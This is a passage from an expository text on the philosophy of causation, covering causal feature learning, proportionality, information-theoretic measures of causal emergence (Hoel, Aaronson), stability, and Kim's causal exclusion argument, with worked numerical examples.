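Drawing a vertical bar on the image doesn't switch on the hidden cause, which is still present half the time. An image without a horizontal bar therefore leads to the behaviour with probability (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25, whether or not it has a vertical bar. Grouping images by the middle column gives four values, and grouping them by the last column gives two, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. As *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) points out, the two groupings differ only in whether an intervention sets the state on which the probability is conditional.

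In this example, each causal group is a union of observational groups, so no observational group needs splitting. Chalupka and colleagues prove that this holds in almost all cases, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero. An exception would arise here if the hidden cause added exactly 0.4. The recorded probability would then be 0.5 both for images with only a vertical bar and for images with only a horizontal bar, although setting them would give 0.3 and 0.7.

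This result, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, saves a great deal of experimental work. An experimenter can sort images by the observational probabilities, test one image from each group, and assign the result to the whole group. The researchers trained a neural network on images labelled in this way and used it to alter other images so that the behaviour would change. At first almost 40% of the alterations failed. In each round, the researchers tested the altered images and added the results to the training data, and after 20 rounds about 6% failed. By then the program was adding and removing horizontal bars and leaving the vertical ones unchanged. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a cause nobody has specified in advance, although the researchers had built the example to contain a simple cause.

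The effect variable may also need to be constructed. A neuroscientist who records from many cells may not know in advance which patterns of activity matter. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) group two outcomes together if they are equally likely after every intervention. They tested this on 100 simulated neurons, some of which pulsed together in response to a horizontal bar and fired in a 30 Hz rhythm in response to a vertical one. The other neurons fell into a strong rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The algorithm sorted the recordings by which images made them likely, and it recovered the four intended responses (pulse, rhythm, both and neither) from 10,000 images. Sorting the recordings by how they looked would have split each of these responses in two according to the other neurons' irrelevant rhythm.

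### Total cholesterol and determinate effects

If every state in a group has the same effect, it doesn't matter which one an experimenter produces. A trainer told to show "a red card" may pick scarlet or crimson, and the probability that the pigeon pecks is 0.9 either way. Philosophers say that setting the card to red has a *determinate* effect on pecking. Many familiar variables lack this property.

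In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower cholesterol. The researchers do not know that total cholesterol depends on two kinds: LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. The table gives the probabilities that Spirtes and Scheines stipulate, along with those for a contrasting case in which the kind of cholesterol makes no difference.

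| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease if the kind matters | Risk if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

When a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the patient's risk is 0.1 or 0.8 if the kind of cholesterol matters, depending on how the doctor does it. With the frequencies of HDL and LDL that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same instruction could protect patients or harm them. If only the total matters, the risk is 0.3 either way. The grouping method gives four groups of one state each when applied to the fourth column, so it cannot produce total cholesterol as a variable. It gives three groups for the fifth column, which are exactly low, medium and high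 total cholesterol.

Whether an intervention has a determinate effect also depends on which effect variable we consider. In both cases, HDL causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has an indeterminate effect on that disease, even when its effect on heart disease is determinate.

Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer the doctor's question when the effect is indeterminate. One can report the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8, assign probabilities to the ways of reaching the medium level and average over them, or decline to answer. They think it is misleading to give a single figure without saying that it is one of several, and they point out that a randomized trial on total cholesterol would produce such a figure. If half the patients reached the medium level by each route, the measured risk would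 be 0.45, which is not the risk on either route. The results would not reveal this, and a second trial with a different drug might produce a quite different figure.

Averages can also hide a difference altogether. Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober described a case in which half the realizers of each high-level state give the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.9. With an even mix of realizers, the average is 0.6 for every high-level state, so changing the high-level state appears to do nothing. Shapiro and Sober concluded that a difference at the lower level need not show up at the higher one. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that the example covers only one way of intervening, and that an experimenter who chose the realizers in other proportions would see a change. This reply seems right, and it suggests that speaking of "the"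 effect of a high-level variable is risky before checking whether the realizers of each state give the effect the same probability.

### The coarsest variable whose effects are determinate

The same paper uses this idea to define proportionality. A variable is proportional to an effect if each of its values has a determinate effect, and no coarser version of the variable has that property. The first requirement corresponds to Yablo's "enough", extended to probabilities, and the second to his "required".

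The definition needs a precise account of "coarser". One variable *refines* another if every value of the finer variable falls under some value of the coarser one, and every value of the coarser one has some value of the finer one under it. This relation can hold between variables that cover different ranges of colours:

- Scarlet/cyan refines red/not red, because scarlet is a kind of red and cyan is a kind of not-red.
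- Scarlet/crimson does not refine red/not red, because neither of its values falls under "not red".
- Scarlet/not scarlet does not refine it either, because "not scarlet" includes crimson as well as cyan and so falls under neither "red" nor "not red".

The third case shows that "not scarlet" is too general, though people usually fault the scarlet claim in Yablo's example for being too specific. Setting a card to "not scarlet" leads to a peck with probability 0.9 if the card is crimson and 0.1 if it is cyan.

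A variable is a *determinate cause* of an effect if each of its values has a determinate effect and at least two have different effects. The paper proves that every refinement of a determinate cause is also a determinate cause.

1. Take any value *x′* of *X′*. It falls under some value *x* of *X*, so setting *x′* is one way of setting *x*. All ways of setting *x* have the same effect on *Y*. Hence all ways of setting *x′* have that effect too, and the effect of *x′* is determinate.
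2. Since *X* is a determinate cause, it has two values, *x₁* and *x₂*, with different effects. By the definition of refinement, *X′* has a value *x₁′* under *x₁* and a value *x₂′* under *x₂*. By the first step, *x₁′* has the same effect as *x₁*, and *x₂′* the same effect as *x₂*. The effects of *x₁′* and *x₂′* therefore differ.

With the four shades, red/not red is a determinate cause, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. It follows that scarlet/cyan, scarlet/lime, crimson/cyan and crimson/lime are determinate causes, and so is the variable with all four shades as separate values. But coarsening a determinate cause does not always produce another one. If we coarsen the four-shade variable into "scarlet or cyan" and "crimson or lime", each value mixes 0.9 with 0.1.

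The theorem gives a reason to prefer the coarser claim, which is more informative because it entails the finer one but is not entailed by it. If red/not red is a determinate cause of pecking, anyone who knows which shades are red can infer that scarlet/cyan is one too. But someone who knows only that scarlet/cyan is a determinate cause cannot infer how often crimson leads to pecking. A similar result holds for explanations of a single peck. If the card was scarlet, then "Sophie pecked because the card was red rather than not red" entails "Sophie pecked because the card was scarlet rather than cyan".

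Describing a cause in more detail can make a causal claim less informative, even though "the card is scarlet" is more informative than "the card is red". Causal claims of this kind are about what follows from what, and a conditional becomes weaker as we add to its if-clause. "If the card is red, Sophie usually pecks" covers more cases than "If the card is scarlet, Sophie usually pecks". The argument applies only to simple claims that one variable causes another. The paper allows that a low-level explanation may include useful details of a mechanism that have no counterpart at the higher level.

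### Woodward's condition P and its replacement

Woodward had reached a similar view in a different way. In 2010 he proposed a condition, P, for how well a causal claim fits its effect. Ideally, the claim should (a) convey accurate information about the conditions under which each state of the effect would occur, and (b) convey only such information, so that every change in the state of the cause changes the effect. RED meets both parts. The scarlet claim, read naturally as having the values *scarlet* and *not scarlet*, violates (a) because it suggests that a crimson card would have prevented the peck. A variable with a separate value for every shade violates (b) because changing scarlet to crimson doesn't affect the pecking.

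Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, found a low-level variable that satisfies P completely and has only two values, *scarlet* and *cyan*. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the information is accurate, and every change in the variable changes the effect. P therefore provides no reason to prefer red/not red. One can build a similar variable for any effect that depends on something an intervention could change. One value describes the actual cause in as much detail as one likes, and the other is any one equally detailed state that would have changed the outcome. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever a weight of at least 20 grams is on its back, and the actual weight is 30 grams. The variable "30 grams/10 grams" satisfies P just as well as "at least 20 grams/less than 20 grams".

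Causal feature learning in its original form cannot rule out scarlet/cyan, because it compares only different ways of dividing up one fixed set of states, and scarlet/cyan leaves out most colours. Under the wider definition of refinement, scarlet/cyan refines red/not red. Since red/not red also has determinate effects, scarlet/cyan is not the coarsest variable that has them.

Shapiro and Sober raised a different difficulty, which concerns part (b). Suppose that *Y* depends on *X* through a function that equals 6 when *X* is either 3 or 22, such as *Y* = 6 + (*X* − 3)(*X* − 22). When *X* is 3, it seems plain that this value caused *Y* to be 6. But changing *X* from 3 to 22 leaves *Y* at 6, so *X* has an alternative state that makes no difference, and by part (b) that counts against the claim. Many respectable scientific laws also give the same output for different inputs, and it would be strange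 to count that against them.

The example also raises a problem for the grouping method, which puts 3 and 22 into one group. These are exactly the inputs that give 6. But suppose an engineer can only raise *X* by one unit. This lowers *Y* from 6 to −12 if *X* starts at 3, and raises it to 26 if *X* starts at 22. The engineer needs to know which value *X* has, and the grouping discards that information. States that have the same effect when somebody sets them may still differ in what happens when somebody adjusts them.

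Woodward accepted both objections and in 2018 replaced P with a comparative principle, P*. Under P*, if several causal claims about the same effect use different variables and all meet the minimal condition M*, we should prefer, other things being equal, those that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes. A claim can fall short by implying a dependence that does not exist or by leaving out one that does. The scarlet/cyan claim is true but does not cover crimson and lime, so P* ranks it below the red claim. P* also drops the requirement that different inputs have different outputs, so Shapiro and Sober's function is acceptable as it stands.

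A drawback of dropping part (b) is that P* ranks the red claim no higher than a complete list of shades with their effects. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, agrees that "*X* was 3 or 22" is no better an explanation than "*X* was 3", but he doubts that this is a reason to give up the preference for red over the complete list. The determinate-effects definition keeps that preference because it requires the coarsest variable, whereas P* only permits a coarse one. That may be enough to justify talk of colours or intentions when finer descriptions exist.

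### Red, tickled or fed

Franklin-Hall expected interventionists to answer her scarlet/cyan example by requiring that a variable cover all the possibilities, a requirement she calls exhaustivity. Her second objection is that this requirement also favors disjunctive variables. If red/not red is better than scarlet/cyan because it covers more of the conditions under which Sophie would peck, then "red or tickled or fed", with the alternative "none of these", is better than red/not red for the same reason. Exhaustivity was meant to select the right variable, but it leads back to the disjunction problem.

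She argues that it would affect real explanations too, because most events could have come about in several ways. Ecologists may explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in foxes the year before. A flood, hunters, an outbreak of rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens would also have reduced the population. An exhaustive variable would have the value "at least one of these happened", which is true but of little use in explaining what happened to the rabbits.

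Franklin-Hall argues that we cannot rely on stability to favour the narrower cause. The red claim depends on good light and working eyes. The claim about the whole list also depends on whatever tickling and feeding require, so more changes in the background could upset it. But we can write the background conditions into the variable: "a red card in good light seen by a working eye, or food in moving air, or ...". No change in the background could then disturb the relation, though the description would be even more unwieldy.

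Causal feature learning does produce the result she describes if we apply it to combinations of states. Suppose that Sophie, when tickled, pecks with probability 0.9 whatever card she is shown.

| Card | Tickled? | Probability of a peck | Probability if the trainer puts up a cyan card and changes nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| red | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| cyan | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
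| cyan | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third column puts the first three rows into one group, "red or tickled", and the last row into another. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* accepts this consequence because it treats proportionality as relative to a chosen space of possibilities. If the space includes tickling, then "red or tickled" is the more proportional variable. In Yablo's story we are supposed to consider only changes of colour, so red/not red is the best variable. This is consistent, but it doesn't answer Franklin-Hall's complaint that interventionists lack a principled limit on variables, because choosing a space limits the variables without giving a principle for the limit. She mentions a related proposal by the philosopher John Campbell, who prefers variables whose values we ourselves can currently manipulate.

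In reply, Woodward first asks what should count as one variable. The trainer can set colour, tickling and feeding independently, so by the test that separated the worm from the card's colour, they are three variables, and a model should have a separate arrow from each to pecking. Combining them into one variable would lose information. For example, if the trainer blindfolds Sophie, colour no longer affects whether she pecks, but tickling still does. And if she pecks at a blue card, it becomes more likely that somebody has tickled or fed her. So by P*, the model with three variables is better than the model with one.

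Franklin-Hall considered an explanation of this kind and thought it would not help the interventionist much. She argues that if an explanation may cite a whole network of causes, a network that uses scarlet/cyan for the actual card can match one that uses red/not red, as long as other parts of the network cover the remaining possibilities. Woodward's criterion seems to rule out this version. A second variable for the other shades of the same card could not vary independently of scarlet/cyan, so all the shades have to go into one colour variable. But that variable may still be very fine-grained, and P* then gives no reason to prefer red/not red to it.

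Blanchard accepts single-cause explanations for the sake of argument and asks what they are for. Interventionists hold that an explanation identifies interventions that would have changed the outcome. By that standard, the red claim includes everything in the scarlet/cyan claim and more, since turning the card cyan is one way of making it not red. The claim about the whole list implies that Sophie would not have pecked if the card had not been red *and* nobody had tickled or fed her. Unlike the red claim, it does not imply that making the card not red would have been enough by itself, because for all it implies, the peck may have been due to tickling. The red claim and the list claim therefore each include something the other omits, so an interventionist can prefer red to scarlet/cyan without having to prefer the list to red.

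An obvious objection is that nobody actually tickled or fed Sophie, so changing the card would have switched the lumped variable to "none of these". Blanchard answers that this would not be an intervention *on* the lumped variable, because an intervention has to take control of a variable away from its usual causes, and someone who changes only the card has no control over whether anyone tickles the pigeon. He also allows for backup causes, and the same difference between the two claims reappears under more refined definitions of a single-case cause that consider what would have happened in suitable circumstances without the backup.

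Blanchard describes this difference as one between alternatives and distinct circumstances. The possibilities that "red" adds to scarlet/cyan are incompatible with those already covered, while tickling is compatible with red. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* calls the distinction bogus, because we can redefine the lumped variable as "red, or tickled without red", and then its possibilities exclude one another too. This shows that incompatibility between descriptions can't be the test, since rewording can so easily produce it. It does not affect Blanchard's point about interventions, because however we word the lumped variable, its first value covers the first three rows of the table, and changing the card stops the pecking only in the first of them.

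The trainer can avoid the trouble by first giving each feature that can be set separately its own variable, then grouping the states of one variable while holding the others fixed. Without tickling, the four shades fall into two groups, red and not red. With tickling, they all have the same effect and form a single group. Red/not red is the coarsest division of the colours that has determinate effects in both conditions.

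## Grading levels of description when none fits exactly

The trainer could group scarlet and crimson together only because they have exactly the same effect in the example. A real pigeon would probably peck slightly more often at one than the other, and a rule that groups only states with equal effects would then put every shade in its own group. Anyone who still explains the peck by the colour red has to say how much that description loses and whether the loss matters. Several philosophers and scientists measure the loss with information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. Others judge a causal claim by how well it holds when circumstances change, which sometimes favours a different level.

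### Measuring a cause's influence in bits

The *entropy* of a variable measures uncertainty about its value. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with a probability of 0.9 leaves only 0.469 bits of uncertainty about whether it will happen. The *mutual information* between two variables is the average amount by which learning the value of one reduces the entropy of the other. To measure causal influence in this way, the experimenter sets the values of the cause instead of observing them:

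information = H(*Y*) − average of H(*Y* | do(*x*)) over the values *x* that the experimenter sets

Suppose the trainer sets each of the four shades equally often, and Sophie pecks with the probabilities from the earlier table (0.9 for scarlet and crimson, 0.1 for cyan and lime). She pecks half the time overall, so the entropy of pecking is 1 bit. Once the trainer has set a shade, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about pecking remain, whichever shade it is. The colour variable therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about pecking.

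Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, used information theory to measure what Woodward calls specificity, roughly how finely one can control the effect by adjusting the cause. A switch that reliably turns a bulb on and off carries 1 bit about the bulb. A dial with 256 settings, each with a different brightness, carries 8 bits. Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz extended the approach to proportionality and stability in *Comparing Causes* (2017). *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) applies such measures to competing causes at higher and lower levels.

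Information alone cannot select a level, because a coarse variable never carries more information than the finer variable it was built from, provided the experimenter sets the detailed states with the same frequencies in both cases. For example, anyone who knows the shade can work out whether it is red. Proportionality adds a preference for less detail, so it favors a variable with few values that keeps all or nearly all of the information. The table compares four candidates, first with crimson at 0.9 and then with crimson at 0.7.

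| Cause variable | Bits needed to specify its value | Bits about pecking, crimson at 0.9 | Bits about pecking, crimson at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four shades | 2 | 0.531 | 0.421 |
| scarlet; crimson; not red | 1.5 | 0.531 | 0.421 |
| red; not red | 1 | 0.531 | 0.397 |
| scarlet; not scarlet | 0.811 | 0.172 | 0.215 |

When the two reds have the same effect, red/not red keeps all the information that the full list of shades gives about Sophie's response, and it takes half as many bits to state. Scarlet/not scarlet loses two thirds of that information, mainly because "not scarlet" groups crimson with the colours Sophie ignores.

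When the probability of a peck at crimson falls to 0.7, red/not red loses 0.023 bits, or about 6% of the information the four shades carry. Whether that justifies also distinguishing scarlet from crimson depends on what the trainer wants to do. If she only has to predict whether Sophie will peck, "yes" is the best guess for both reds, so the distinction never changes her prediction. If she wants as many pecks as possible, she should always show scarlet, which brings 90 pecks in 100 trials, while choosing at random between the reds would bring 80. The information loss is the same in both cases, so an information measure can rank descriptions by how much they lose, but deciding which loss is acceptable also requires knowing how it affects the trainer's goal.

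The average loss can also hide a large error about a rare state. Suppose there are 100 shades of red and 100 other shades, all set equally often, and Sophie treats one red shade as if it were blue. Red/not red now loses about 0.012 bits, half as much as before, but a trainer who relies on "red" for that shade expects 90 pecks in 100 and gets 10. So it makes sense to report the widest gap within a group alongside the average loss, especially where a mistake about one state would be serious.

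Chance differences between observed counts also almost always make the finer variable appear to carry some extra bits of information. An investigator who adopts every distinction that raises the total will therefore end up adopting some that reflect only chance.

### How often each state is set

Griffiths and colleagues showed that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. For example, if Sophie's trainer shows a red card only once in 100 trials and keeps everything else the same, colour carries roughly 0.025 bits of information about pecking instead of 0.531. Each card still has the same effect on Sophie, but the number falls because the trainer now seldom uses the cards that make her peck.

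The neuroscientist Erik Hoel fixes the frequencies of interventions by convention. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he sets a system to each of its states equally often and calculates the mutual information between these interventions and the system's next state. This quantity, the system's *effective information*, goes back to work by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used it to argue for *causal emergence*, which occurs when a coarse description of a system has more effective information than the detailed one.

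His simplest example has eight states. From any of states 1 to 7, the system moves at random to one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. State 8 always stays as it is. The calculation for the detailed description runs as follows:

1. If an experimenter sets all eight states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so its entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.
2. Setting state 8 leaves no uncertainty about the next state. Setting any other state leaves log₂ 7 = 2.807 bits.
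3. The average uncertainty that remains is 7/8 × 2.807 = 2.456 bits, so the effective information is 3 − 2.456, or about 0.54 bits.

We can group states 1 to 7 as A and leave state 8 on its own as B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Setting A and B equally often gives exactly 1 bit of effective information, which is more than the detailed description has.

Hoel explains the gain by splitting effective information into parts:

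effective information = log₂ *n* × (determinism − degeneracy)

Here *n* is the number of states. *Determinism* is the degree to which each state leads reliably to a particular successor, and *degeneracy* is the degree to which different states lead to the same successor. The detailed description has a size term of 3 bits but a difference in brackets of only 0.18, while the two-group description has a size term of 1 bit and a difference of 1. Coarse-graining always shrinks the size term, so causal emergence occurs when the difference grows enough to make up for it.

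A coarser description can have more effective information even when a system does not behave randomly. Hoel also describes a network of six logic gates that follow their rules without error but often send different inputs to the same output. The network has 2.43 bits of effective information when described in detail and 3 bits at a coarser level. He compares coarse-graining with an error-correcting code, which makes a noisy telephone line reliable by using only signals that the receiver can tell apart.

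### The objection that nothing has been gained

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson attributed the gain to normalization. He used a simpler system in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 stays put. The figures are the same, 0.54 bits for the detailed description and 1 bit for the coarse one. He pointed out that setting the system to each of the eight states equally often puts it in group A (states 1 to 7) seven times out of eight, whereas Hoel's calculation for the groups puts it there half the time. The two figures therefore come from different experiments. If the coarse frequencies have to follow from the detailed ones, the coarse description can never have the higher figure.

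Recalculating Hoel's own example with the same frequencies at both levels confirms this.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Bits, eight states | Bits, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| all eight states equally often | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| state 8 half the time, the other seven sharing the rest | 1 | 1 |

Hoel compares the upper left figure with the lower right one. Within each row, the two descriptions carry the same amount of information, so grouping the seven states makes no difference, as one would expect if A has a determinate effect on which group comes next. This is a good reason to prefer the coarse description, which carries as much information with less detail, but it doesn't show that the coarse level has any extra influence.

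Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replied that using the same intervention frequencies at both levels would make causal claims about large things depend on irrelevant facts about small ones. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb flips it up and down equally often, as in a randomized trial. Hoel argued that Aaronson's proposal would require her to weight the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that realize each. He added that a coarse description may leave out a component, and that using the same interventions at both levels would then mean leaving it out of the detailed description too.

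Neither running the trial nor comparing levels of description requires counting atoms. An experimenter can reasonably flip the switch half the time each way, start from those coarse frequencies, half for A and half for B, and ask what the detailed description adds. In the eight-state system it adds nothing, however the experimenter divides A's half among the seven states, because all seven have the same effects. The division matters only when the states in a group have different effects, and then Hoel needs it too. He defines an intervention on a group as the equally weighted average of interventions on its members, which nobody can calculate without knowing what the members are.

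This averaging is a problem in its own right, because it can make effective information favour a group whose members do different things. Consider a system with three states:

| Present state | Next state is 1 | Next state is 2 | Next state is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The detailed description has 0.730 bits of effective information. Merging states 1 and 2 raises this to 0.758, so the merged description is better by Hoel's criterion. The merged state leads to state 3 with a probability of 0.1, but neither state 1 nor state 2 has that probability, just as a single risk figure for medium cholesterol may be accurate for no patient. If we instead set the three original states equally often at both levels, the merged description has 0.658 bits, 0.072 fewer than the detailed one.

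Hoel accepted the criticism that effective information is only one possible measure of causal strength and that no one had proved it is the right one. Despite the dispute, *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still follows the convention of setting the coarse states equally often and dividing each intervention evenly among the detailed states in the group. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later work also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy, which limits how much information a grouping can discard.

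### Hoel's 2025 revision

In *Now published*, Hoel concedes that the original theory did not convince everyone, partly because of its measure, effective information. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) drops that measure. The paper cites Aaronson, Lin Lin Lee and Frederick Eberhardt (who helped develop causal feature learning) as critics of the measure's reliance on equal frequencies.

The new version starts from the *sufficiency* and *necessity* of a cause for an effect. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when one of the other possible causes occurs instead. In Hoel's example, a room's temperature is necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact arrangement of the room's particles is not, since many other arrangements would produce the same reading. These quantities are close to Yablo's "enough" and "required",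 but they come in degrees.

Hoel averages each quantity over the whole system, adds the averages and subtracts 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1. He also uses a version built on determinism and degeneracy, whose score is the bracketed term in the earlier formula, without the size term. He then groups the states a few at a time, starting from the most detailed description, and records how much each step raises the score. The sum of these gains is the system's causal emergence. In one eight-state example, grouping four states with identical effects raises the score from 0.66 to 1, and further grouping adds nothing.

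This procedure credits several levels at once, whereas the 2013 theory selected only one. Hoel uses the entropy of the gains to measure how evenly they are spread, and calls this measure *emergent complexity*. It is 1.67 bits for a system with two blocks of interchangeable states, where most of the gain comes at the last step, and 2.07 bits for a similar system with some structure inside the blocks. The result depends on the order in which states are grouped, and checking every order is impractical for large systems. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel 2025) extends the analysis from one sequence of groupings to the full set of scales.

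The revision addresses part of the criticism. Hoel now scores a grouping only if it predicts the same movements as the detailed description over the next five steps, from every starting state. This test excludes the merger of states 1 and 2 in the three-state system. He also reports that the gains persist when the coarse frequencies follow from the detailed ones, as Aaronson had demanded.

The gains from grouping states persist because the score now measures how much irrelevant detail the grouping removes. In one of Hoel's test cases, eight states form two blocks of four, and each state leads to any member of its own block with probability 1/4. The detailed and coarse descriptions both carry 1 bit. The score divides that by the number of bits needed to specify a state, which is 3 for the detailed description and 1 for the coarse one, so they score 1/3 and 1. This is useful to know and very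 close to proportionality, but calling the gain additional causal power seems misleading.

A score of this kind can also favour a description that is too coarse. Suppose a lamp has 256 levels of brightness, and each setting of its dial produces the chosen level 99% of the time and otherwise a random level from the same half of the range. The full dial carries about 7.85 bits and scores 0.98. Dividing the settings into "dim" and "bright" gives a perfect score of 1 but only 1 bit. Hoel's method assigns nearly all of the total to the detailed level, which is reasonable. Choosing the level with the highest score would give up almost seven bits of control to remove a small amount of noise. For this reason, Hoel allows an investigator who wants a single level to bring back the size term, but the investigator then has to decide how much weight to give it.

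### Stability and its two kinds

These figures describe a cause in one set of circumstances, while Woodward's notion of stability concerns what happens when the circumstances change. A causal relation is stable to the extent that it continues to hold across different background circumstances, which are conditions that the values of the cause and effect variables don't specify. Woodward gives more weight to circumstances that people regard as important.

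Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2017), in *Stability, breadth and guidance*, argue that the term "stability" covers two different virtues. One claim has more *breadth* than another if it holds in every circumstance where the other holds, and in some others too. In an example they take from Woodward, a gene inclines people to take risks, and one carrier has gone bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping" because it holds wherever there is any risk to take, not only where people can afford to jump and have somewhere to do it.

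In that example, the broader claim describes the effect more generally. A claim can also be broader because it is about a different cause of the same effect. Pregnancy sometimes causes a pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) by causing thrombosis, and smoking can also cause thrombosis. The claim that thrombosis causes embolisms therefore holds in more circumstances than the claim that pregnancy causes them.

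*Guidance* is the virtue of stating the conditions on which a relation depends. If only LDL does the damage, "high cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high LDL causes heart disease" are true of the same patients, so neither is broader. The LDL claim is better because it excludes patients whose cholesterol is high only because of their HDL. Blanchard and colleagues summarize the difference between breadth and guidance as one between including cases that belong and excluding cases that don't.

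They also argue that earlier accounts of good explanation each captured only guidance or only breadth. In 2003, Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward focused on guidance, judging an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, Newton's law explains the fall of an object from the tower of Pisa better than Galileo's, because we can also use it to work out what would happen if the Earth had a different mass. Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski focused on breadth in 2010, asking whether the same explanation would remain correct if the background changed.

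The information measures can miss both. Blanchard and colleagues note that two causal relations may be equally strong on average across a population when one holds everywhere and the other holds strongly in some groups and not at all in others. If every carrier of the gene happened to live next to a bungee-jumping site, the gene might predict jumping as well as it predicts risk-taking, but the jumping claim would fail once a carrier moved away. Experimenters have to vary the background as well as the cause to find such differences.

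### When stability and proportionality disagree

Blanchard and colleagues describe breadth as closely connected to proportionality, and the two often favour the same description. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* allows that they may favour different ones, and treats proportionality as one criterion that an investigator may sometimes compromise for others, such as stability.

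Suppose a sample of fresh water has frozen at −17.3°C. Blanchard and colleagues point out that "the temperature was below 0°C" is the proportional cause, because exact temperatures add detail that makes no difference to whether the water freezes. But the claim about 0°C depends on the water being fresh, since seawater begins to freeze near −2°C and stays liquid at −1°C. The claim that water turns to ice at −17.3°C and not at 10°C covers only two temperatures, but it holds in more circumstances because it is true of both fresh water and seawater.

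Proportionality and stability can also favour different descriptions in Sophie's case. Suppose that in daylight she pecks at scarlet and crimson cards with probability 0.9, as before, but that at dusk she no longer responds to crimson and pecks at it with probability 0.1. The other shades have the same effects as in daylight. In daylight, red/not red is the coarsest variable with determinate effects. At dusk its effects are not determinate, because she pecks at a red card with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its shade. The claim that scarlet rather than cyan makes Sophie peck holds in both kinds of light, so stability favours "scarlet", whereas proportionality in daylight favours "red".

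| Cause variable | Bits about pecking in daylight | Bits about pecking at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| red; not red | 0.531 | 0.147 |
| scarlet; not scarlet | 0.172 | 0.412 |
| scarlet; crimson; not red | 0.531 | 0.412 |

If the trainer has to use the same two-valued variable in all conditions, red/not red is the better choice unless more than about 57% of the trials take place at dusk. This figure comes from averaging the bits each variable carries over the two kinds of light, and it holds only if a bit is worth the same in daylight as at dusk. That may not be true if, say, she sells tickets to an evening show.

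She could avoid the choice by using three values, which lose no information in either light. This applies the earlier rule of finding the coarsest division with determinate effects in every condition. But the distinction between scarlet and crimson makes no difference to Sophie's pecking in daylight, and every further condition the trainer wants to cover may require another distinction. She might eventually need a separate value for every shade, with a table of lighting conditions beside it. The trainer could also keep "red" and claim only that red cards make Sophie peck in daylight. That claim gives more guidance than the original because it mentions the lighting, but it applies no more widely. For a trainer who never works at dusk, it is probably the best of the three options.

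## Checking whether the underlying physical state displaces the higher-level cause

Even if "red" describes the cause of Sophie's peck better than "scarlet" does, a sceptic can reply that the physical state of the card does the causing and that "red" is only a convenient label for it. Kim argued similarly that if an intention is distinct from the brain state that realizes it, the brain state does all the causing and leaves nothing for the intention to do. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, points out that the same reasoning would imply that blood type does not cause resistance to malaria and that acidity does not cause corrosion.

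### Kim's argument

Cai (2018), in *Causal Exclusion and Causal Autonomism*, breaks the argument into five premises:

- *Supervenience*: mental properties supervene on physical ones.
- *Irreducibility*: a mental property is distinct from the physical property that realizes it.
- *Closure*: whenever something physical happens, some physical cause was enough to bring it about.
- *Exclusion*: an event cannot have two sufficient causes at once, except in cases of genuine overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot.
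- *Non-overdetermination*: a mental property and its realizer do not overdetermine an effect in this way.

Suppose that a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit causes its arm to move. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The movement is a physical event, so by Closure it has a sufficient physical cause. The obvious candidate is the pattern of neural firing that realizes the intention.
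2. By Irreducibility, the intention and the firing pattern are distinct, so the movement seems to have two causes.
3. By Exclusion and Non-overdetermination, it can have only one.
4. If we dropped the firing pattern, Closure would send us looking for another physical cause, and the same competition would begin again. So we have to drop the intention.

Kim concluded that physicalists must either identify mental properties with physical ones or accept epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states accompany brain activity without affecting anything.

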